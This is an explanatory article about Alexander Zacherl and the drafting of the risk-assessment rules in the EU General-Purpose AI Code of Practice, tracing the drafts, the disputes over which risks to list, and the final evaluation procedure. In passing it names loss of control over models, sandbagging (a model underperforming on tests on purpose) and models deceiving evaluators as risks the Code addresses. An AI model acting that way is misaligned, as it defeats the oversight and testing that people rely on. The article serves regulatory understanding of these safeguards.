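# Alexander Zacherl and risk assessment in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

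## Zacherl's appointment and the task of Working Group 2, 2024

Alexander Zacherl is a German systems designer who has worked on video games, simulated worlds for AI research and tests of advanced AI models. In September 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind models such as those in chatbots, appointed him to help draft rules for those companies. The rules became part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Zacherl was a vice-chair of Working Group 2, which had to work out how a company should identify and assess the most serious risks from its most capable models. Matthias Samwald chaired the group and Marta Ziosi was the other vice-chair.

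### The law behind the Code

The Code adds detail to the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for these models fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must have some technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have many more duties, and Working Group 2 dealt only with these providers.

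Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

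The Act defines systemic risk as "specific" to high-impact capabilities, so a provider can argue that a risk falls outside the definition if a much weaker model could cause the same harm in the same way. The list of harms, however, is broad, since "society as a whole" could cover almost anything. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, which invited people to join the drafting, restated the definition loosely, with an "or" between the parts that could suggest any one of them was enough. The Act requires the link to high-impact capabilities in every case.

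Capabilities are hard to measure, so the EU AI Act uses computing power as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

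The Act allows exceptions to the presumption in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to show that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk, and the Commission must reject the argument if the provider does not substantiate it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In doing so, it considers factors such as the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The threshold was meant to change over time, and the chairs later warned that it would soon cover too many models.

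Once a model is in this class, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives its provider four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to document that testing;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
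- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 describes each duty in only a few lines. It does not specify which tests reflect the state of the art, how hard a tester must try to elicit an ability before concluding that a model lacks it, or how much risk is too much. A company could not tell from Article 55 alone whether it had done enough.

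Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. These should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and set out how providers assess and manage them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a first code. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. This gave providers a reason to take part, because they would have had much less say over those rules.

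### What a provider gains by signing

Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with Article 55 is mandatory. The EU AI Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal European technical standard. Following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, but following a code does not. A provider that has signed the Code or one of its chapters can cite its adherence as evidence, but the AI Office still decides case by case whether the provider has met the law.

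Even so, providers have considerable incentives to sign. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means building and defending its own case from scratch. It can also expect more requests for information. The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may treat those commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. It also promised that, for the first year from 2 August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act.

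A code has this effect only after the authorities have judged it adequate. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after its publication, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The original Article 56 also let the Commission take the stronger step of giving a code "general validity" across the EU. It was never quite clear what that would have meant for companies that had not signed. In July 2026 the EU replaced the relevant paragraph of Article 56 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission now assesses adequacy by itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer confer general validity.

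### How the AI Office organised the drafting

The AI Office published its call on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, because the Act left only nine months for the work. Providers, other companies, civil society groups and academics had until 25 August to apply. Companies had to show that they operated or planned to operate in the EU, and civil society groups had to show that they had a presence there. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise. Meanwhile, the AI Office ran a public consultation that received 427 submissions, and the first draft drew on them. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

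Participants could join as many of the four working groups as they liked. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models. The other three covered the duties for models with systemic risk. Working Group 2 dealt with risk identification and assessment, Working Group 3 with technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 with companies' internal risk management and governance.

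The European AI Office tasked Working Group 2 with detailing a taxonomy of systemic risks "based on a proposal by the AI Office", and with identifying and detailing technical measures for assessing those risks, including model evaluation (testing what a model can do, tends to do or causes) and adversarial testing. Because the group started from the AI Office's proposal, its list of risks cannot be attributed to the group alone.

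The work of Groups 2, 3 and 4 overlapped from the start. Article 55 covers assessing and mitigating risks in the same sentence, and a company can hardly judge whether a risk is acceptable without looking at its safeguards. The three groups eventually wrote one joint text, the Safety and Security Chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts an online copy of the Code, lists all three under that chapter.

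Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups. The AI Office chose them from academics and independent experts who had volunteered, based on their expertise, ability to do the job, and independence. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the outcome. The Commission's announcement of the appointments, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, also lists geographical diversity and gender balance as criteria. The positions were unpaid, and the AI Office warned applicants to expect weekly commitments and periods of intensive work.

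Officially, the chairs' main task was to moderate discussions and synthesise what others submitted, but in practice they wrote the drafts. Unlike the people who normally draft European technical standards, they did not have to reach consensus, so they could adopt a rule that many participants opposed, and sometimes did. The AI Office gave them legal advice and worked with them throughout, and providers met them in separate workshops during the drafting rounds. The call had also provided for one chair to coordinate all four groups, but the AI Office never appointed one.

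Samwald is an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna who studies how AI can speed up scientific research and improve medicine, and how to keep such systems safe and reliable. Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she worked on standards for the most advanced AI after a doctorate on algorithmic bias. Zacherl is the only one of the thirteen whose official biography gives no current institution. It describes him as "an independent Systems Designer".

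### Zacherl's earlier work

He came to AI from video games. He co-founded the studio Bit Barons and later Fairytale Distillery, where he designed *The Exiled*, a competitive online game. *Alexander Zacherl*, a page in the MobyGames database of game credits, also lists him as a designer of the iPad game *San Juan* (2012) and credits him with additional design on *SpellForce III* (2017). In between, he taught game design and helped run events for developers in Munich. He says he is interested in the social dynamics that emerge in complex systems where people both cooperate and compete.

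Zacherl worked as an environment designer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so what it can learn depends heavily on the environment in which it practises. Zacherl worked on simulations for research with several learning agents at once, and on environments in which people could interact with the agents.

He counts two DeepMind papers from this period among his own, both by large teams. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) tested whether an artificial agent could learn a skill by watching someone else. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in an order it did not know, while another player who knew the order moved around the same space. The trained agents followed the expert and could keep repeating the route after the expert had left. This worked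 with human experts too, although the training had used no human data. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested how fast an agent could adapt to unfamiliar problems. The team trained it on a vast range of generated tasks in a three-dimensional world, then gave it new ones with hidden rules and a handful of attempts at each. It worked out the rules by experiment and improved from one attempt to the next, about as fast as human players. Both papers are now out of date as measures of what AI can do, but both relied on careful tests with tasks that the agents had not seen in training.

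Zacherl then moved to the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the Commission's biography in IEU Monitoring, he was there when it began and helped build two of its teams, one for technical research and one for evaluations of autonomous systems. Such evaluations typically give a model a goal and some tools, and measure how far it gets without human help. Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI also highlighted Zacherl's "very early" arrival at the institute when presenting the Code's chairs in a 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*.

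Zacherl's career may have influenced the Code's rules on model evaluation, but this is a weak inference. He plainly knew from practice how an evaluation can go wrong, and the AI Office presumably chose him partly for that. But Samwald had also worked on evaluations, as Campos mentioned in the same talk, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of Working Group 3, had co-founded the institute where Zacherl built his teams. Any of the three could have brought the same lessons to the text.

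### What can be attributed to Zacherl

No known public record ties a passage on risk assessment to one member of Working Group 2. The first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* each list Zacherl as one of thirteen signatories, distinguished only by his role in the group. The final Safety and Security Chapter also lists its chairs and vice-chairs together. Zacherl himself says only that he helped write the Code.

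Zacherl held office from September 2024 to July 2025 and shares responsibility for the texts he signed with others. No published evidence shows that he devised a particular rule, or that he argued for one and lost.

Much of that evidence may exist in submissions, comments on drafts and the memories of those who took part. However, each chair signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting process for five years after the Code's publication. Zacherl therefore cannot explain who proposed what until 10 July 2030, unless the AI Office approves it in writing.

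## Three drafts and the dispute over which risks to include, November 2024 to July 2025

The confidentiality declaration covers the chairs' discussions, but all three drafts are public. In the second and third, the chairs added notes on what they had changed and, less often, why. These collective notes show how the rules on risk assessment developed.

### How a drafting round worked

The second round began on 19 December 2024, when the AI Office published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and ended on 11 March 2025, when the chairs replaced it with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Working Group 2 met on 15 January to discuss the second draft, led by its chair and vice-chairs. The members of all four groups met in a plenary, and the chairs held separate workshops with providers and met representatives of the member states and the European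 Parliament. Participants could also comment in writing through a survey, which closed on 15 January and drew 336 submissions, according to the third draft.

The first round was even faster. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions, and the chairs published a new draft three weeks later. They said in its opening statement that they had mostly added detail and clarified the text, and that they might not have reached the passages that stayed the same. So the chairs had not necessarily rejected an objection that had no effect on the second draft.

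### The first draft, 14 November 2024

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) ran to 36 pages, and its authors called it "light in detail". Signatories had to treat six things as systemic risks:

- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
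- the automated use of models for AI research, which could speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Providers could add other risks, such as major accidents or mass surveillance, but did not have to. The drafters had not yet settled on the criteria for listing a risk as systemic. They asked participants which criteria to use, and how the Code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

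For each risk, a provider had to work out how its model could cause harm and how probable each pathway was. It then had to sort the model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies into tiers of severity, including at least one that would be intolerable without safeguards, and forecast when it would develop a model that showed warning signs of danger. The provider had to draw its evidence partly from general research and partly from "best-in-class" model evaluations. These had to include enough elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out a model's full abilities, to avoid underestimating the model. Testers had to examine the model both in the kinds of product that people would probably build with it and in whatever set-up revealed its greatest potential for harm.

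Providers had to collect evidence at regular points in training. The drafters suggested doing this at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. After releasing a model, providers had to repeat the relevant evaluations at least every six months. Much of this was still in outline, and the drafters asked what the tiers should be and what "high scientific rigour" should mean in practice.

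### Hugging Face's case against the list

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, and many of its users are small companies or open-source contributors. In its post *EU AI Act* (12 December 2024), the company objected to most of the risks listed in the first draft. It considered the weapons risks remote. It argued that manipulation depends too much on context to measure in the model alone, and that loss of control had no clear definition or threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and how). It did not consider automated AI research a risk, though it thought such research might make other risks worse. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that a provider could link them to measurable properties of a model outside a particular use.

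Hugging Face's larger complaint was about what the list left out. It expected most of the harm to be unintentional, as companies put immature AI into critical services on a huge scale. Faulty AI-generated code could cause a global outage like the one that followed the CrowdStrike failure, or an authority could rely on a model's summary of someone's history when deciding on their benefits. The company suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that the largest developers' safety policies already covered, because those developers would agree to them more readily. Smaller firms would then have to work on problems with little shared evidence and few open tools. Hugging Face proposed grouping risks by how the harm comes about, with separate categories for inappropriate deployment in critical settings, information security and abuse at scale. It also wanted people outside the companies to direct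 the research.

The second draft gives some support to the suspicion about large developers. In it, the chairs published the considerations behind their choice of risks. One was whether existing work, including work by providers, had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed, which favours the risks that large laboratories already study.

Hugging Face's alternative relies on a broader definition of "high-impact capabilities" than the Act's. The company included whatever a system's sellers claim it can do, such as writing secure code. Under the Act's definition, an outage that a much weaker model could also have caused may not qualify, however bad it is. The drafters were also writing for models that companies would release in 2025 and later, so they had reason to include dangers for which the evidence in 2024 was still limited.

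### The second draft, 19 December 2024

The second draft had 66 pages and five required risks. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry and became an example under "loss of human oversight", the new name for loss of control. The drafters did not explain this move directly, but they noted that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", which is close to what Hugging Face had argued a week earlier. Providers had to define an unacceptable tier for every risk they identified, so the change meant they no longer needed a separate one for automated research.

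The second draft kept discrimination on the list but described it at greater length and more carefully, covering discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies and excluding deliberate misuse. As examples, the drafters said that many organisations might use a model for high-stakes decisions about people, or that a biased model might pass its bias on to the many products other firms build on it. The second example is the best argument for making the model's provider responsible, since a firm that builds a recruitment tool may be unable to find or correct bias in the underlying model.

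In a note added to the chapter, the AI Office warned that the list, and some of the reasoning behind it, "might ultimately be better placed" in official guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. Moving them there would have taken the most disputed part of Working Group 2's task out of the Code. The next draft instead kept the list in the Code and moved it to an appendix.

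Most of the added length was detail. The drafters now defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would count among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. They explained what makes an evaluation rigorous, including sample sizes and checks that the test questions had not leaked into the training data. A provider that did not build products itself had to use its licence terms to require customers to evaluate the model inside their products.

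The drafters also attached provisional key performance indicators, numerical targets that would show whether a provider was keeping its commitments. For the highest risk tier, 80 per cent of the evaluations a provider reported had to be state of the art, and half of them had to have been reproduced. Providers were to spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, unless they were small companies or released only open-source models. For evaluations at the highest tier, a provider's engineering hours on elicitation were to average 75 per cent of those it spent on its largest internal project unrelated to safety.

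### The third draft, 11 March 2025

The drafters had removed the indicators by March. They had concluded that many were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. For example, a provider could raise its share of state-of-the-art evaluations by leaving its weaker ones out of the report. The drafters also decided that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been enough anyway.

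The third draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs split the draft into four documents. Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote the Safety and Security section, which listed the risks in its first appendix. The chairs also set up a website with an explainer and answers to common questions.

Only four risks were now compulsory: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control got its old name back because participants had found it clearer. It still included automated AI research. The concern was that such research could produce new models with systemic risk before anyone had adequate safeguards for them. Discrimination moved to a second list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", as an example of a risk to fundamental rights.

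| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required, with a new definition |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
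| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required, in narrower terms | On the second list |

The drafters also redefined manipulation in the third draft, and this change matters almost as much as the removal of discrimination. In the second draft, they had described manipulation as a threat to fundamental rights or democratic values, with election interference as their first example. In the third, they described it as distorting behaviour so that people make harmful decisions, and their examples included fraud and the manipulation of powerful decision-makers. They dropped election interference from the examples and put "risk to democratic processes" on the second list.

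The drafters said they had concentrated on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They thought some of the risks they had removed were serious but better handled by other laws, including the EU's data protection law, its Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the AI Act's rules for AI systems. This answer is reasonable where the harm depends on how someone uses a model, but weaker for the drafters' earlier example of a biased model whose bias spreads to many products, because most of those laws place duties on the firms that build or run the products.

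It was unclear how optional the second list was. Under the measure, providers "shall" also select any other systemic risk that they can reasonably foresee from their model, provided that it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But in their note on the list, the drafters wrote of "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which sounds voluntary. A company that wanted to do little could point to the note and to its own role in deciding what was foreseeable.

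The drafters also changed how providers had to assess the risks that remained. For each one, a provider had to write at least one scenario describing the sources of the risk and how the model could lead to the harm. Evaluations then had to produce measurements relevant to these scenarios. Evaluators had to elicit the upper limit of a model's abilities and reduce the chance that the model would deceive them. If a scenario involved a malicious user, their elicitation also had to match what such a user could realistically achieve. The drafters specified what experience evaluators needed and suggested that 20 business days would usually be enough for their work.

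Other requirements became lighter. Systemic risk tiers, the measurable levels at which a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, were now compulsory only for the four main risks, and providers no longer had to aim for a scale that allowed comparison between companies. They had to forecast dangerous capabilities but not outcomes such as widespread economic damage, which participants had said were harder to predict. They had to repeat evaluations when particular events gave them reason to, rather than every six months. They could also reuse results from an earlier model that had proved safe if the new one derived directly from it and was no more capable. The drafters worried that a loose version of this rule would open "a big loop-hole", and asked for criticism.

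### The negotiators' letter

In March 2025, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency. The others came from political groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. The eight protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become entirely voluntary, and said they had never intended this. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

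They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess. Under the Act, coverage depends mainly on a model's capabilities, but the negotiators wanted no further narrowing of the risks to be assessed. They pointed out that the Commission can designate a model partly because many people use it, so it would be odd to let its provider disregard the harms that come from that wide use. They also cited Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions discrimination, disinformation and effects on democratic processes. Finally, they argued that a code of practice cannot rewrite the essential parts of a law, because EU case law reserves those to the legislature.

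The recital is strong evidence of what the negotiators intended, and it makes it hard to argue that discrimination can never be a systemic risk. However, the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" appears in the Act's definition of systemic risk, not only in its rules for classifying models. The drafters therefore had to apply some version of that test, whatever the negotiators intended. The Act does not specify how strict the test should be, and the third draft was stricter than the first two.

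### Who influenced the text

Critics also complained that separate workshops gave providers privileged access to the chairs. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the copyright part of Working Group 1, has replied that Article 56(3) of the Act supports this arrangement. That paragraph lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". This wording gives providers a special position, but it does not require separate meetings with the chairs, and it is not evidence of how much those meetings changed the text. For the last round, the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

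The drafters' notes usually attribute objections to "stakeholders" or "respondents", which makes the providers' influence hard to measure. Some objections plainly reflect the concerns of companies. The first draft, for example, required providers to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start requiring strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs dropped the rule in the second draft. But not every change favoured the companies. The third draft required providers to pay outside experts and representatives of the public appropriately for helping with evaluations, and to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12.

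Peukert thinks the outcome cannot be attributed to the chairs, the providers or the Commission alone. The chairs wrote the text, and the groups' styles drifted apart. Two law professors wrote the copyright part in dense legal language, while the safety part was full of explanatory boxes and notes. Providers commented in every round and could decline to sign. The Commission organised the process and could impose its own rules if the Code failed. Peukert reads the AI Office's note in the second draft as a sign that the participants disagreed about what the Code should cover. He helped lead the process he defends, which gives him a stake in it. He worked in another group, so he is a better witness to the process as a whole than to Working Group 2's choice of risks.

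When the third draft came out, the European Commission still expected a final Code in May. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. After another round of written comments and meetings, the Commission published the final version on 10 July, 23 days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

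## How the final Code tells providers to assess risk, July 2025

The final Safety and Security Chapter has ten commitments and four appendices. Judging by its remit, Working Group 2's task seems to match Commitments 2 to 4, on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. It also seems to match Appendices 1 to 3, which contain the lists of risks, the rules for models that closely resemble earlier ones, and the standards for model evaluations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists all nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 on its title page and does not attribute parts of the chapter to particular groups. Neither does *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), Zacherl's unofficial online edition of the text.

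The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to complete the full procedure at least once before it places a model on the EU market. It must repeat the procedure when something undermines its earlier conclusions, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it chooses and justifies.

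### Identifying the risks

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. The first is an open search, in which they list risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on the examples in Appendix 1, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The examples also include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which the first draft had left as an open question.

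The signatory then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk has to meet the Act's definition, including the requirement that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatory also considers six other characteristics, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. The appendix also lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 features of a model's set-up or surroundings, such as its access to tools. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos said he had probably never seen such good lists of this kind.

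The second route consists of four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more destructive;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
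- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory cannot drop any of these four risks by arguing that it fails the Act's test. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as a mandatory floor. The drafters also revised the definition of manipulation again, restoring the mention of harm to democratic processes, which the third draft had moved to its second list.

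For every risk from either route, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). The third draft required at least one per risk, but the final text requires an "appropriate" number and level of detail. These scenarios later determine which attackers the evaluators have to imitate.

### Analysing each risk

The analysis starts with information that does not depend on the particular model (Measure 3.1). A signatory might review research, search incident databases, study what competing models can do, or interview experts and people the model could affect. It must then use what it learns to inform the design of its evaluations.

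Evaluations under Measure 3.2 can take many forms, including sets of questions and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Researchers can also study a "model organism", a model they have deliberately trained to have a dangerous trait. The signatory must include open-ended testing as well, because a fixed test only finds the problems its designers thought of.

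All of this has to be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. The second draft tied the term to what most AI safety researchers would consider the best indicators. The final definition does not specify whose opinion decides what qualifies, so the AI Office and a signatory could easily disagree.

A test score does not show how much harm a model would do. An attacker who gets working malicious code from a model still has to break into a network, avoid detection and cause damage. In risk modelling (Measure 3.3), the signatory builds on its scenarios to trace these pathways from the model to the harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4). It may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or it may just call a risk "moderate" or "critical". This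 allows for how little anyone knows about some of these risks, but it may also make two companies' estimates impossible to compare.

After release, the signatory must keep collecting information, for instance from users' reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and monitoring of online forums and known malware (Measure 3.5). It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

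### Standards for the evaluations

Appendix 3 sets three standards of rigour for the evaluations in a full assessment. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

The rules on elicitation address tests that understate what a model can do. This can happen because the testers used poor instructions or gave the model too little computing time, or because the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both problems. As in the third draft, their elicitation must match what the misusers in the relevant scenario could manage, and it must also reflect the tools and software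 people will probably use with the model. A scenario about a well-funded criminal group therefore requires more work than one about a lone amateur. A signatory could be tempted to write scenarios with weak attackers, though the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques would still apply.

Evaluators need technical skill, knowledge of the risk, and enough computing power, staff and time. The appendix keeps the third draft's guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations. The figure is an example, so a shorter evaluation does not automatically break the Code.

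In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. This is not required if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the latter case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

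*GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the advocacy organisation ALLAI, objects to both exceptions. ALLAI, whose president Catelijne Muller took part in the drafting, argues that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, where and how. This is true, but Appendix 2 requires much more than a similar architecture. The signatory must not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that could materially raise it. These conditions largely close the loophole that the drafters had worried about in March.

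The choice of reference model is a weaker point. A signatory can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published, even one that never went through the full procedure, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A signatory could therefore compare a new model with one that no external evaluator has tested.

### Deciding whether to proceed

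For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define systemic risk tiers (Measure 4.1). The tiers must be measurable, be based at least on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must describe and justify these tiers and criteria, and the safeguards it would need at each tier, in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk.

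When a provider applies the tiers, it adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the chance that the tests understated the model's capabilities, that the model will improve after the assessment, or that people will get around the safeguards. Each individual risk must be acceptable, as must the overall risk.

If the risks are acceptable, the signatory may go ahead. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures (Measure 4.2), which can mean holding the model back, restricting access to it, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. It then identifies, analyses and judges the risks again. The same applies if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The rule covers development and a company's own use of a model as well as release, but the full assessment only has to be complete before release. ALLAI is concerned about the period before then, when a capable model could leak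 or an insider could misuse it.

### An invented example: cyber offence

Suppose a signatory is assessing a new model for cyber offence. The Code sets no numbers for this, and the figures here are invented. In the signatory's scenario, a criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks and shut them down. The signatory's evaluators give the model 200 realistic hacking tasks. Under the signatory's framework, one risk tier begins at 40 per cent success on these tasks and the next at 70 per cent. In the lower of these two tiers, the risk is acceptable only with strong safeguards.

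The model completes 62 tasks, or 31 per cent. Outside testers with more time have scored up to 10 percentage points higher than the signatory on past models, so the signatory adds a 10-point margin for under-elicitation. This brings the score to 41 per cent, and the signatory treats the first tier as reached. The model has not reached the 70 per cent tier, so the signatory meets the rule that at least one tier must remain unreached.

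The signatory now has to mitigate the risk and reassess it. It might filter out requests for attack code and give only vetted users access to the model's full hacking abilities. These safeguards do not make the model less capable, so its adjusted score stays at 41 per cent. In the second round, the signatory has to establish whether the criminals in the scenario could get past the safeguards, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

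The signatory also estimates the risk in the Code's format of probability by damage. In its report to the AI Office, it must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model:

| | Fully elicited model | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of such an attack in a year | 1–3% | 0.2–1% |
| Damage if it happens | €200–500 million | €200–500 million |
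| Probability multiplied by damage | €2–15 million a year | €0.4–5 million a year |

The last row is ordinary arithmetic that the Code does not require, and the Code does not specify whether €5 million a year is too much. With a margin of 8 points, the adjusted score would have been 39 per cent and the model would have stayed below the first tier. The outcome therefore depended on the threshold and the margin, both of which the signatory chose.

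### Who decides what is acceptable

ALLAI considers this discretion unacceptable. It argues that commercial companies should not decide how much risk society has to bear, and that no systemic risk is acceptable.

The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them. ALLAI asks why anyone would release a model that had shown it could help develop weapons, other than for profit. Finding a dangerous ability in testing does not show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and the same knowledge of biology can be valuable in medicine. ALLAI also makes a more modest request, that companies at least explain the public benefit of releasing such a model, which the Code does not require.

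The objection to companies setting their own tiers is more serious. The Code addresses it by requiring companies to justify their choices to the AI Office. A signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of settling it. The AI Office should therefore see the tiers about a week before release at the latest. The signatory must also prepare a Model Report with a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

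Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time that model goes on the market, so ALLAI's claim that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment is wrong as it stands. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and immediately provides an interim report with its main justification. ALLAI still has a point about oversight, because the report may arrive on the day of release and the signatory does not need the AI Office's approval to proceed.

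Gardhouse and colleagues also object to how often the Code lets signatories choose measures they consider "appropriate" or state of the art. They argue that this flexibility may help the Code adapt over time, but that it also invites different interpretations and complicates enforcement. If one company sets its tier at 40 per cent on its own task set and another at 60 per cent on a different one, the AI Office cannot easily tell which is stricter and has to examine each justification separately.

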